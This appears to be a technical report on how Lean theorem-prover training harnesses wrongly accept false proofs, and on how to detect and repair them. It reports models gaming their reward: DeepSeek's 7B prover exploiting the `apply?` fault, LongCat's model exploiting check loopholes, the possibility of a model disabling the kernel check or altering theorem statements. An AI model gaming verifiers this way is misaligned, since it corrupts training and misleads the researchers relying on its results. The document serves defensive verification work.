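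Language models can help review suspicious proofs. GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean, and both identified the `apply?` line as a gap. But both also judged the correct proof of `mathd_numbertheory_221` invalid, and Thomas Zhu found that o3 had invented several errors in the false proof. Both models did better when asked only whether each intermediate claim was true, but this approach misses true claims that lack a proof. Model judgments are therefore useful for choosing which proofs to recheck, but too unreliable to decide whether a proof is valid.

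### How many proofs to recheck

These signs help only if someone notices a pattern. Rechecking a random sample of accepted proofs with a stricter tool can find false proofs that look ordinary.

Suppose a share *f* of the accepted proofs are false. A random sample of *n* contains no false proof with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be at most 0.05, so

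*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

For *f* = 0.01 the result is 298.07, so the team has to recheck 299 proofs.

| False share of accepted proofs | Sample size for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The share *f* of accepted proofs that are false differs from the false-accept rate *a* in the previous section, which is the share of wrong proofs that are accepted. On hard theorems *f* can be much larger than *a*. In the earlier example with *a* = 0.5%, about 34% of the accepted proofs were false, and a sample of eight would be enough.

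Sampling hard theorems separately reduces the number of proofs that must be checked to find a false one. Suppose 90% of the accepted proofs are for easy theorems and all of them are correct, while 10% of those for hard theorems are false. Then 1% of all accepted proofs are false, and a random sample of them needs 299 proofs to have a 95% chance of including a false one. A random sample from the hard theorems alone needs 29.

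The formula holds only if the stricter tool recognizes every false proof. If it recognizes only half of them, the team needs to sample 598 proofs to find a 1% share of false ones. Rechecks that time out don't count toward the total. The team also needs a new sample at each stage of training, because an exploit may appear or spread after the last sample.

### What the independent checkers do

**lean4checker** sends every declaration in a compiled Lean file through the kernel again, starting from the environment that the imports provide. This catches declarations that a program added without a kernel check. The `--fresh` option also rechecks the imports, but it runs in a single thread and can take much longer. Lean has included the tool as leanchecker since version 4.28.0, according to Reservoir's *Deprecated*, the notice that replaced the tool's old documentation. The tool uses Lean's own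 kernel, so it doesn't protect against kernel bugs. It also doesn't check whether the file contains the intended theorem. As Mario Carneiro pointed out in Rute's thread, an empty compiled file could pass such a check.

**Lewis's autograder** searches the submission for a theorem whose name and type match the official statement. It then checks the theorem's axioms against a list, which an instructor can set for each problem. The current version confirms the result with comparator, a stricter tool described below. The documentation specifies at least two processors and 3 GB of memory. The autograder's check of definitions is still experimental, and it can't grade new data types.

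**SafeVerify** compares two compiled files, one with the official statements and one with the submission. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool first replays both files through the kernel. For each official declaration, the submission must then contain a declaration with the same name, kind and type, and may use only the three standard axioms. Definitions must also match, except where the official file leaves them open with `sorry`. Zhu had worried that SafeVerify shared the fault in `#print axioms`, but withdrew the objection after learning that SafeVerify looks for axioms only after the replay.

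SafeVerify does not replay imports, so Carneiro noticed that a submission could import a second file containing unchecked declarations. In training, this matters only if the model can create files that its proof imports.

**Comparator** comes from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. The team supplies a trusted "challenge" file with the official statement, and the model's file is the "solution". Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the steps:

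1. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox.
2. A separate program, also in a sandbox, converts the compiled files into a plain export format. Comparator reads only the exports, because a specially made compiled file could attack any program that loads it.
3. Comparator checks that everything the official statement refers to is identical in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
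5. It sends the whole solution through the kernel, including the parts of Mathlib that the file imports.

Comparator has an option to add nanoda as a second kernel, so that a false proof has to get past both. This would have helped against the kernel bug of July 2026, which nanoda did not have. The documentation also requires that the solution has not been compiled beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge file. A training harness can easily break this condition by running the model's file first, in which case comparator needs a clean copy of the project.

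**LeanParanoia** needs only the name of a theorem. Reservoir's *LeanParanoia* lists 13 checks that users can disable individually, including searches for `sorry`, compiler replacements and unusual axioms, and a replay through the kernel. The tool also rejects text such as `local instance`, which would catch the redefined `+` but might also reject legitimate proofs. Because it has no official statement to compare against, it can't check whether the model has proved the right theorem, and according to its documentation it can't guarantee soundness. Its output lists each failed check, so it is most useful for finding why a proof is suspicious.

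| Tool | Needs the official statement | Main gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | No | Missing theorems, placeholders and changed statements | Replay of one file, or of all imports with `--fresh` |
| Autograder | Yes | Definitions and new data types | At least 3 GB of memory, plus a run of comparator |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Files that the submission imports | Replay of two files |
| Comparator | Yes | Bugs in the sandbox or in every kernel used | About 20 to 100 seconds in reported tests |
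| LeanParanoia | No | The wrong theorem under the right name | Replay, shorter if the user chooses to trust Mathlib |

None of these tools can detect that the official statement is wrong. Most of them also can't confirm proofs by `native_decide`, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

### Would comparator have caught the `apply?` fault?

Comparator's documentation contradicts the claim by Ammanamanchi and colleagues that the tool does not address the `apply?` fault. If comparator succeeds, every theorem on the team's list exists in the solution, has the official statement and has passed the kernel. In DeepSeek's false proofs, Lean never added the theorem to the environment, so the compiled file contained no theorem that comparator could match to the official statement.

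Rute had asked about this kind of exploit before comparator's release, when he listed crashes that keep a theorem out of the environment. Henrik Böving, who wrote comparator, answered that the tool works from the compiled solution and doesn't accept a theorem that is missing from it.

The claim is true in a narrower sense, because Comparator does not repair Lean and would protect training only if the harness used its verdict. A harness that relies on Lean's messages alone would still reward the false proof. Nobody in the thread reported running Comparator on DeepSeek's proofs, which would require a version of the export program that works with Lean 4.9.0. But the documentation leaves little doubt that Comparator would reject them.

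### An axiom check on every compiled proof

A test that takes much less work can also change a benchmark result considerably. In August 2026, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* reported an audit of three provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover, on miniF2F, PutnamBench and two physics benchmarks. For every proof that compiled, the researchers added `#print axioms` to the file and compiled it again. If the listed axioms included `sorryAx`, they removed the proof from the results.

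The table compares two methods by how many of PutnamBench's 659 problems they solved. One simply samples whole proofs, and the other is a tree search that plans the proof in ordinary language and uses Lean's verdicts to decide which plans to pursue.

| Prover and method | Attempts per problem | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek, plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
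| DeepSeek, tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| DeepSeek, tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |
| Goedel, plain sampling | 32 | 18 | 18 |
| Goedel, plain sampling | 128 | 22 | 22 |
| Goedel, tree search | 32 | 26 | 26 |
| Goedel, tree search | 128 | 36 | 36 |

The audit removed between 31% and 44% of DeepSeek's solutions on PutnamBench and none on the other benchmarks. Goedel's and Kimina's models lost no solutions on any benchmark. With tree search, DeepSeek's model had seemed better than Goedel's, by 27 to 26 and by 44 to 36, but after the audit it was clearly worse.

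Tree search produced more false proofs than plain sampling, but it also produced more correct ones, and the share of false proofs was similar for both. Search could plausibly increase false proofs, because a false accept makes it continue with the plan that led to it, but the researchers do not attribute the false proofs to the search. The PutnamBench figures come from single runs.

The paper's own example is evidence against its claim that the false proofs come from the `apply?` fault of Lean 4.9.0 and that this fault persists in Lean 4.15.0, the version used in the study. With that fault, the theorem is missing from the environment and `#print axioms` reports an unknown constant. For DeepSeek's proof of `putnam_1997_b5`, the command listed `sorryAx` and the three standard axioms, so the theorem was in the environment. Lean 4.15.0 should log a `sorry` warning when it adds such a theorem.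 The printed proof also contains none of the cardinal lemmas associated with the old fault.

When the researchers removed `apply?` from the proof, the proof no longer compiled, which confirms that `apply?` had filled a gap with a placeholder. Newer versions of `apply?` also do this, but the fault in the older version of Lean was that it gave no warning about the placeholder.

Lean most likely gave the warning and the study's own software missed it. In May 2025 the Kimina server had correctly marked another of DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs as incomplete. The paper describes the original test both as a check by the Kimina server for `sorry` declarations and as a search of the source text for `sorry`. A text search would miss `apply?`. The software might also have read the wrong field of the server's reply, such as `has_error`, or only the `sorries` list, which the Reservoir documentation of the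 REPL shows as separate from the warning.

Lean or the server may still have lost the warning in these cases. The paper does not explain how its software read warnings. The server's full reply for `putnam_1997_b5` would show whether this happened. A test with a failed `apply?` before the experiment would have exposed the problem, whatever its cause.

The audited numbers may still be too high. The prompt lets the model write the theorem declaration itself, so the model could change the statement it is meant to prove. The protocol doesn't check for this, because it removes a proof only if its axioms include `sorryAx`.

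### Strict checks and the cost of waiting

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a repaired version of Lean, checking the output of `#print axioms`, and making the verification behind training rewards as strict as possible. *AXLE* likewise warns that a lenient verifier would teach the model to game the reward. Rute gave the example of a model that could learn that some proofs pass the tactics but fail in the kernel, and begin to switch the kernel check off. If it did so rarely, nobody might notice.

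The objection to strict checks is that they are slow. Chris Bailey wrote in Rute's earlier thread that a full replay of the environment is unsuitable for a training loop. Jannis Limperg explained in the thread about comparator that GPUs stand idle while the harness checks each batch of proofs, which is expensive. Böving agreed that comparator was too slow for training. It took about 20 seconds on one processor core to check a recent proof of an Erdős problem, and he guessed that training needed checks to take a second or less.

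Rute replied that only proofs that compile need the strict check, which saves a lot of time. The next table gives the estimated extra time for a batch of 1,024 attempts with 64 checks running at once, based on the median times from AXLE's test (0.97 seconds for its own verifier and 95.7 seconds for comparator) and Böving's figure of 20 seconds.

| Proofs that compile | AXLE's verifier | Comparator at 20 s | Comparator at 95.7 s |
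|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (50%) | 8 s | 160 s | 766 s |
| 102 (10%) | 2 s | 40 s | 191 s |
| 10 (1%) | 1 s | 20 s | 96 s |

A training step in the EPFL experiments took about 1,050 seconds. Comparator would add 15% to 73% to that time if half the proofs compiled, but only 2% to 9% if 1% did. Strict checks add the least time on hard theorems, where fewer proofs compile and false accepts do the most harm.

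These estimates are optimistic for comparator, because a few slow checks, like those that timed out in AXLE's test, can hold up a whole batch. Memory use can also be high, since the sample request in Axiom Math's *comparator* allows 4,096 MB per check, or 256 GB for 64 at once. That service also supports only Lean 4.21.0, so it could reject correct proofs written for another version.

Much of comparator's work is the same for every proof. Böving described a shortcut that treats theorems from a trusted copy of Mathlib as axioms, so the kernel doesn't recheck their proofs. He didn't want to include it in the official tool, because "it passed comparator" would then no longer have one clear meaning. Niels Voss asked that any faster version at least have a different name.

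The throughput objection is a good reason not to run comparator on every proof, but not a good reason to avoid strict checks in general. A harness can apply the acceptance rule given earlier to every proof and replay the accepted files without rechecking Mathlib. Comparator can then recheck a random sample and the first accepted proof of each hard theorem while training continues. At the times above, a sample of 299 proofs would take two to eight minutes with 64 processes.

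## Repairing a pipeline after a bug is found

When a recheck turns up a false proof, more than the harness needs repair. By then the proof may be in the training data, the model may have learned to write similar ones, and a published score may include it. The developers have to reproduce the fault, stop rewarding proofs that depend on it, recheck the stored proofs, clean the training data, decide whether to retrain, and correct their results. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the best-documented case, although volunteers did most of the publicly known work.

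### Reproducing the fault and stopping the reward

Training should stop as soon as someone confirms a false accept, because every further update may strengthen the exploit. The developers then need the exact Lean version, Mathlib commit, REPL and file header that produced it. The volunteers who examined DeepSeek's proofs had to approximate DeepSeek's setup. According to Auguste Poiroux in Jiang's thread, DeepSeek used a separate copy of Mathlib and a fixed version of a modified REPL. Poiroux ran a newer REPL adapted to Lean 4.9.0, and Deming Xu used the test release 4.9.0-rc2.

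The next step is to shorten the example. DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof is about 90 lines long, and its `apply?` call printed about 800 lines of suggestions in one of Xu's runs. Zhu and Morrison's three-line version doesn't need Mathlib, so anyone can quickly try it on another version of Lean.

The fastest way to stop rewarding the exploit is to reject every proof that contains `apply?`, but this is acceptable only as a brief stopgap. As Rute noted in the list for DeepSeek, `apply?` can also solve a goal legitimately, and the ban would miss any other tactic that leaves a placeholder without an error. Looking up the theorem in the environment stops this whole class of exploits.

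The short example should stay in the test suite permanently. The test should pass whenever the harness rejects the example, whatever the message. Lewis's autograder gives different messages for it on Lean 4.9.0 and 4.15.0, so a test for one exact message would fail after an upgrade even though the harness still worked. Adding a correct proof that uses the same ingredients, such as `Cardinal.toNat`, also helps, because a crude repair may reject that too.

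### Why upgrading Lean is not a free repair

Rute also asked DeepSeek to upgrade Lean for its next model. A newer version would have removed the `apply?` fault but also rejected many correct proofs. Of the 439 released miniF2F solutions, 73 failed on Lean 4.19.0. Rechecks on 4.9.0 had confirmed all but one of the 439, so at least 72 of the 73 were correct in the version they were written for. On 4.19.0, the released solutions cover 75% of miniF2F instead of 90%.

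The causes included renamed theorems, stack overflows, changes in how Lean groups operators, and failures of the `norm_cast` tactic. Raising the recursion limit repairs only seven of the proofs, so someone has to rewrite or drop the other 66. If they stay in the training data unchanged, the model will keep learning names that no longer exist.

A new version can also introduce new faults. In Lean 4.19.0, `#print axioms` began to miss some placeholders, so a team that upgraded to it and relied on that command alone would have replaced one source of false accepts with another. More than a year later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct because of a fault in every stable version up to that one.

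Cosmetic changes to Lean's output can also break a harness. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of how provers use feedback from Lean, corrected its search for the `sorry` warning, which had missed warnings that put the word in backticks. In the 2025 discussions of DeepSeek's proofs, the same warning had straight quotation marks, so the original search was probably written for the older format. The fault affected 224 attempts, all by a Qwen model.

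Sometimes a problem's formal statement changes between versions of a benchmark. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a textbook exercise about perfect sets in the ProofNet benchmark. Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet came out, so the original statement spelled out the condition. A later version uses Mathlib's new definition. A mathematician would treat the two statements as the same, but a proof of one is not a proof of the other until someone has proved them equivalent in Lean.

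Staying on an old version also has drawbacks. Ren and colleagues left out nine of PutnamBench's 658 problems because those problems didn't work with Lean 4.9.0, but still reported scores out of 658. The old faults also remain. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* used Lean 4.9.0-rc1 for all its experiments in 2026, with rewards from a REPL. That release has the `apply?` fault and accepted Kurkiewicz's false lemma without a warning.

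It is safer to repair the harness on the current version of the proof assistant first, then upgrade between training runs. This is feasible. In DeepSeek's case, GasStationManager and Rob Lewis each adapted a checker to Lean 4.9.0 within days. Before upgrading, the team can run its stored proofs on both versions and group the changed verdicts by cause.

### Rechecking the stored proofs

Volunteers rechecked DeepSeek's 439 released miniF2F proofs in several ways during the first week of May 2025:

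| Volunteer | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deming Xu | Overnight build, then a search of the output | No `sorry` warning for the false proof |
| Deming Xu | `#print axioms` on every theorem | Two theorems missing |
| RexWang | `#print axioms` on every theorem | Only the false proof failed |
| GasStationManager | SafeVerify | False proof missing, one check unfinished |

Xu also counted 217 files for the test half of the benchmark and 222 for the validation half. The test count matches the 88.9% in the paper. The count is worth doing before any recheck, since a recheck can't confirm the score if the archive lacks some of the claimed solutions.

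The second theorem missing from Xu's results was `mathd_numbertheory_221`. Its proof was correct, but the check ran out of memory and did not finish. If DeepSeek had deleted every proof that failed Xu's test, it would have deleted as many correct proofs as false ones.

SafeVerify compares each proof file with a file containing the official statement of the problem. On Zhu's advice, GasStationManager made the official files by copying DeepSeek's files and replacing each proof with `sorry`. If the model had added a definition that changed a theorem's meaning, the definition would have been in both files and SafeVerify would have found no difference. GasStationManager considered the method safe as long as DeepSeek's model had written only the part after the statement. Developers should use their original problem files instead.

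The volunteers could check only what DeepSeek had published, but a developer has to recheck every accepted proof that entered training. Rechecking a million stored proofs would take only about 46 hours at the 0.164 seconds per proof that the EPFL researchers measured for the Kimina server.

This works only if the team saved complete files and the version and settings used for each. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* had kept such records. After correcting the search for `sorry`, the researchers resubmitted all 7,217 remaining successes across 33 files, and no verdict changed. The recheck used the same version of Lean and the same corrected search, so it could not reveal a fault in either. An independent checker would have made the result more convincing.

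If a bug caused false rejects, the team needs to recheck the proofs that failed rather than those that passed. Expert iteration doesn't train on failed proofs, so the team may not have kept them, but without at least a sample it can't find out which correct proofs the checker wrongly rejected.

### Removing false proofs from the training data

Deleting a false proof from a public archive doesn't remove it from the data that trained the model. In a pipeline like DeepSeek's, one false accept can affect several kinds of data:

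| Data | How Ren and colleagues built it | What a repair involves |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs from expert iteration | Added each proof that Lean accepted | Delete false proofs and mark their theorems unsolved |
| First chain-of-thought examples | Joined proofs of subgoals and added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning | Recheck the joined proof, and delete the reasoning with it if it fails |
| Problems for reinforcement learning | Chose hard problems that the model could already solve | Choose again with the repaired harness |
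| Data for the 7B model | Took output from the 671B model's training and proofs from expert iteration | Recheck both sources |

After fixing a bug, it is easy to forget to mark falsely accepted theorems as unsolved again. In each round of expert iteration, DeepSeek's prover attempted only the hard problems that earlier rounds had left unsolved. A false accept therefore removes a theorem from the list before the model has found a real proof, and the model may never try it again.

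The chain-of-thought examples need particular care because there were only hundreds of them and they influenced everything the model learned afterward. A placeholder in one subgoal makes the whole joined proof invalid, even if the other parts are correct.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a ByteDance prover that stores each lemma once it compiles and reuses it in later steps. Its developers also chose training problems by how often an earlier model had solved them, dropping those it had solved more than three times and those it could not solve under any prompt. If the harness had wrongly accepted some of the earlier model's proofs, correcting only the reward would leave a badly chosen set of problems.

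The team should delete only the proofs that fail the recheck, and use suspicious text such as `apply?` only to decide which proofs to check first. Deleting every proof that contains `apply?` would also remove correct proofs in which it found a suitable lemma.

### Rolling back or retraining

Once the reward is correct, developers can continue with the current model, return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), or train again on cleaned data.

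*LongCat-Flash-Prover* provides the clearest public example of a rollback. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of accepted proofs in training rose sharply. The developers traced the rise to loopholes in their proof check. They added a test of each proof's abstract syntax tree, the structure a parser builds from the text, and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the model that had exploited the loopholes, at step 100, with the model retrained under the new check, at step 96. Each wrote proofs for 1,024 training problems.

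| Proofs that passed | Exploiting model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic syntax check | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| With the syntax-tree test added | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The exploiting model was a much weaker prover by the stricter count, even though it had trained slightly longer. If the developers had continued from step 100 with the repaired reward, the model would first have had to regain lost ability. They lost only about 20 steps of training by going back.

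The comparison is limited because 216 of the repaired model's 715 basic passes still failed the new test. Some of these may be remnants of the exploit. Training can only reinforce a trick the model has already tried, so step 80 may already have been too late for a clean start. The new test may also reject some correct proofs.

To decide where to restart, the team can recheck a sample of accepted proofs from several saved checkpoints and return to the last one before false proofs became common. This is a better guide than a rising curve. If the exploit steadily became more common, the team can test the middle checkpoint first and keep halving the range, so 16 checkpoints need about four audits. The team also has to discard any proofs that later checkpoints added to the training data.

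The case for retraining DeepSeek's 671B model is weak, since all 217 of its released proofs for the miniF2F test set and all 49 of its PutnamBench proofs were sound. The case is stronger for the 7B model, because the audit in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* showed that its released weights still produced false proofs in 2026, a year after DeepSeek had corrected its paper.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) used the 7B model as one of two starting points for more reinforcement learning, and reports that its reward kept rising. Further training should weaken an inherited habit of exploiting the bug if the harness is sound, but would strengthen it if the harness relied on messages from Lean 4.9.0. The reward could rise in either case, so a team that starts from these weights should audit them first.

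### Correcting published scores

George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, asked DeepSeek for its proofs on the day of the release and had them by May 5. Checking them took another month, and until then nobody outside DeepSeek knew how many were valid. On May 6 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whose slide for an upcoming talk in Oxford said "about 40", asked in Jiang's thread for a better number. Rute expected the total to stay close to 49, because only one miniF2F proof had turned out false and the paper had reported the cardinal trick only for the smaller model.

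Rute was right. On June 3 Tsoukalas reported that all 49 proofs had passed SafeVerify. But Tsoukalas had also compared them with the informal solutions and found that two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems. Correcting those statements reduced the total to 47. DeepSeek's harness had checked all 49 proofs correctly, and SafeVerify could not have detected the two faulty statements.

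| Result | First reported | Later | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test, 671B model | 217 of 244 | Unchanged | – |
| miniF2F validation, one algebra category | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 | False accept |
| PutnamBench, 671B model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 | Two faulty statements |
| PutnamBench, 7B model without chain of thought | 23 of 658 | "Several" solutions used the bug | False accepts |

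The change in the algebra category lowers the total for the validation half from 222 to 221 of 244 (91.0% to 90.6%). The 7B result needed the larger correction because the first paper had presented it as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

The revised paper still reported no use of the bug by the 671B model, although the original had listed the false validation proof among that model's results. The correction would have been more useful if it had named the model that wrote the proof.

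Rute noticed that the revised paper also disclosed a different kind of false success, in which the model exploited contradictory assumptions in a problem from CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, an early version of this problem assumed that an infinite word had no period smaller than *N*. But shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so 0 always counts as a period. The assumption is therefore false, and the only fix is to rewrite the problem statement.

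A corrected score should come with the version of the benchmark it refers to. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least five widely used variants of miniF2F, and papers often don't specify which one they used. *Seed-Prover 1.5*, by contrast, gives its Lean version (4.22.0) and identifies three Erdős problems that its developers removed because of errors in the formal statements.

### Repairs that nobody has described

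None of the sources cited here describes a harness repair for Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover, Seed-Prover, Leanabell-Prover or Mistral's work on Lean. In some cases there may have been little to repair. The Kimina server marked DeepSeek's `apply?` proof as incomplete from the start, and Lean 4.22.0 includes both fixes for that fault. But a team that fixes a bug before publication has little reason to report it, so we can't infer much from the lack of reports about how common such bugs are.

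A proof disappeared from the archive, but outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek also removed it from the training data or changed its harness. A participant in Jiang's thread knew of no training code that the company had released.

These sources also do not report anyone retraining a prover on cleaned data. LongCat's developers repaired the reward and returned to an earlier checkpoint, which is different from deleting false proofs and retraining. The closest measurement is Zhu and Kang's experiment with corrected database-query problems, but it dealt with faulty problems, and how much a prover gains from removing false proofs is still unknown.
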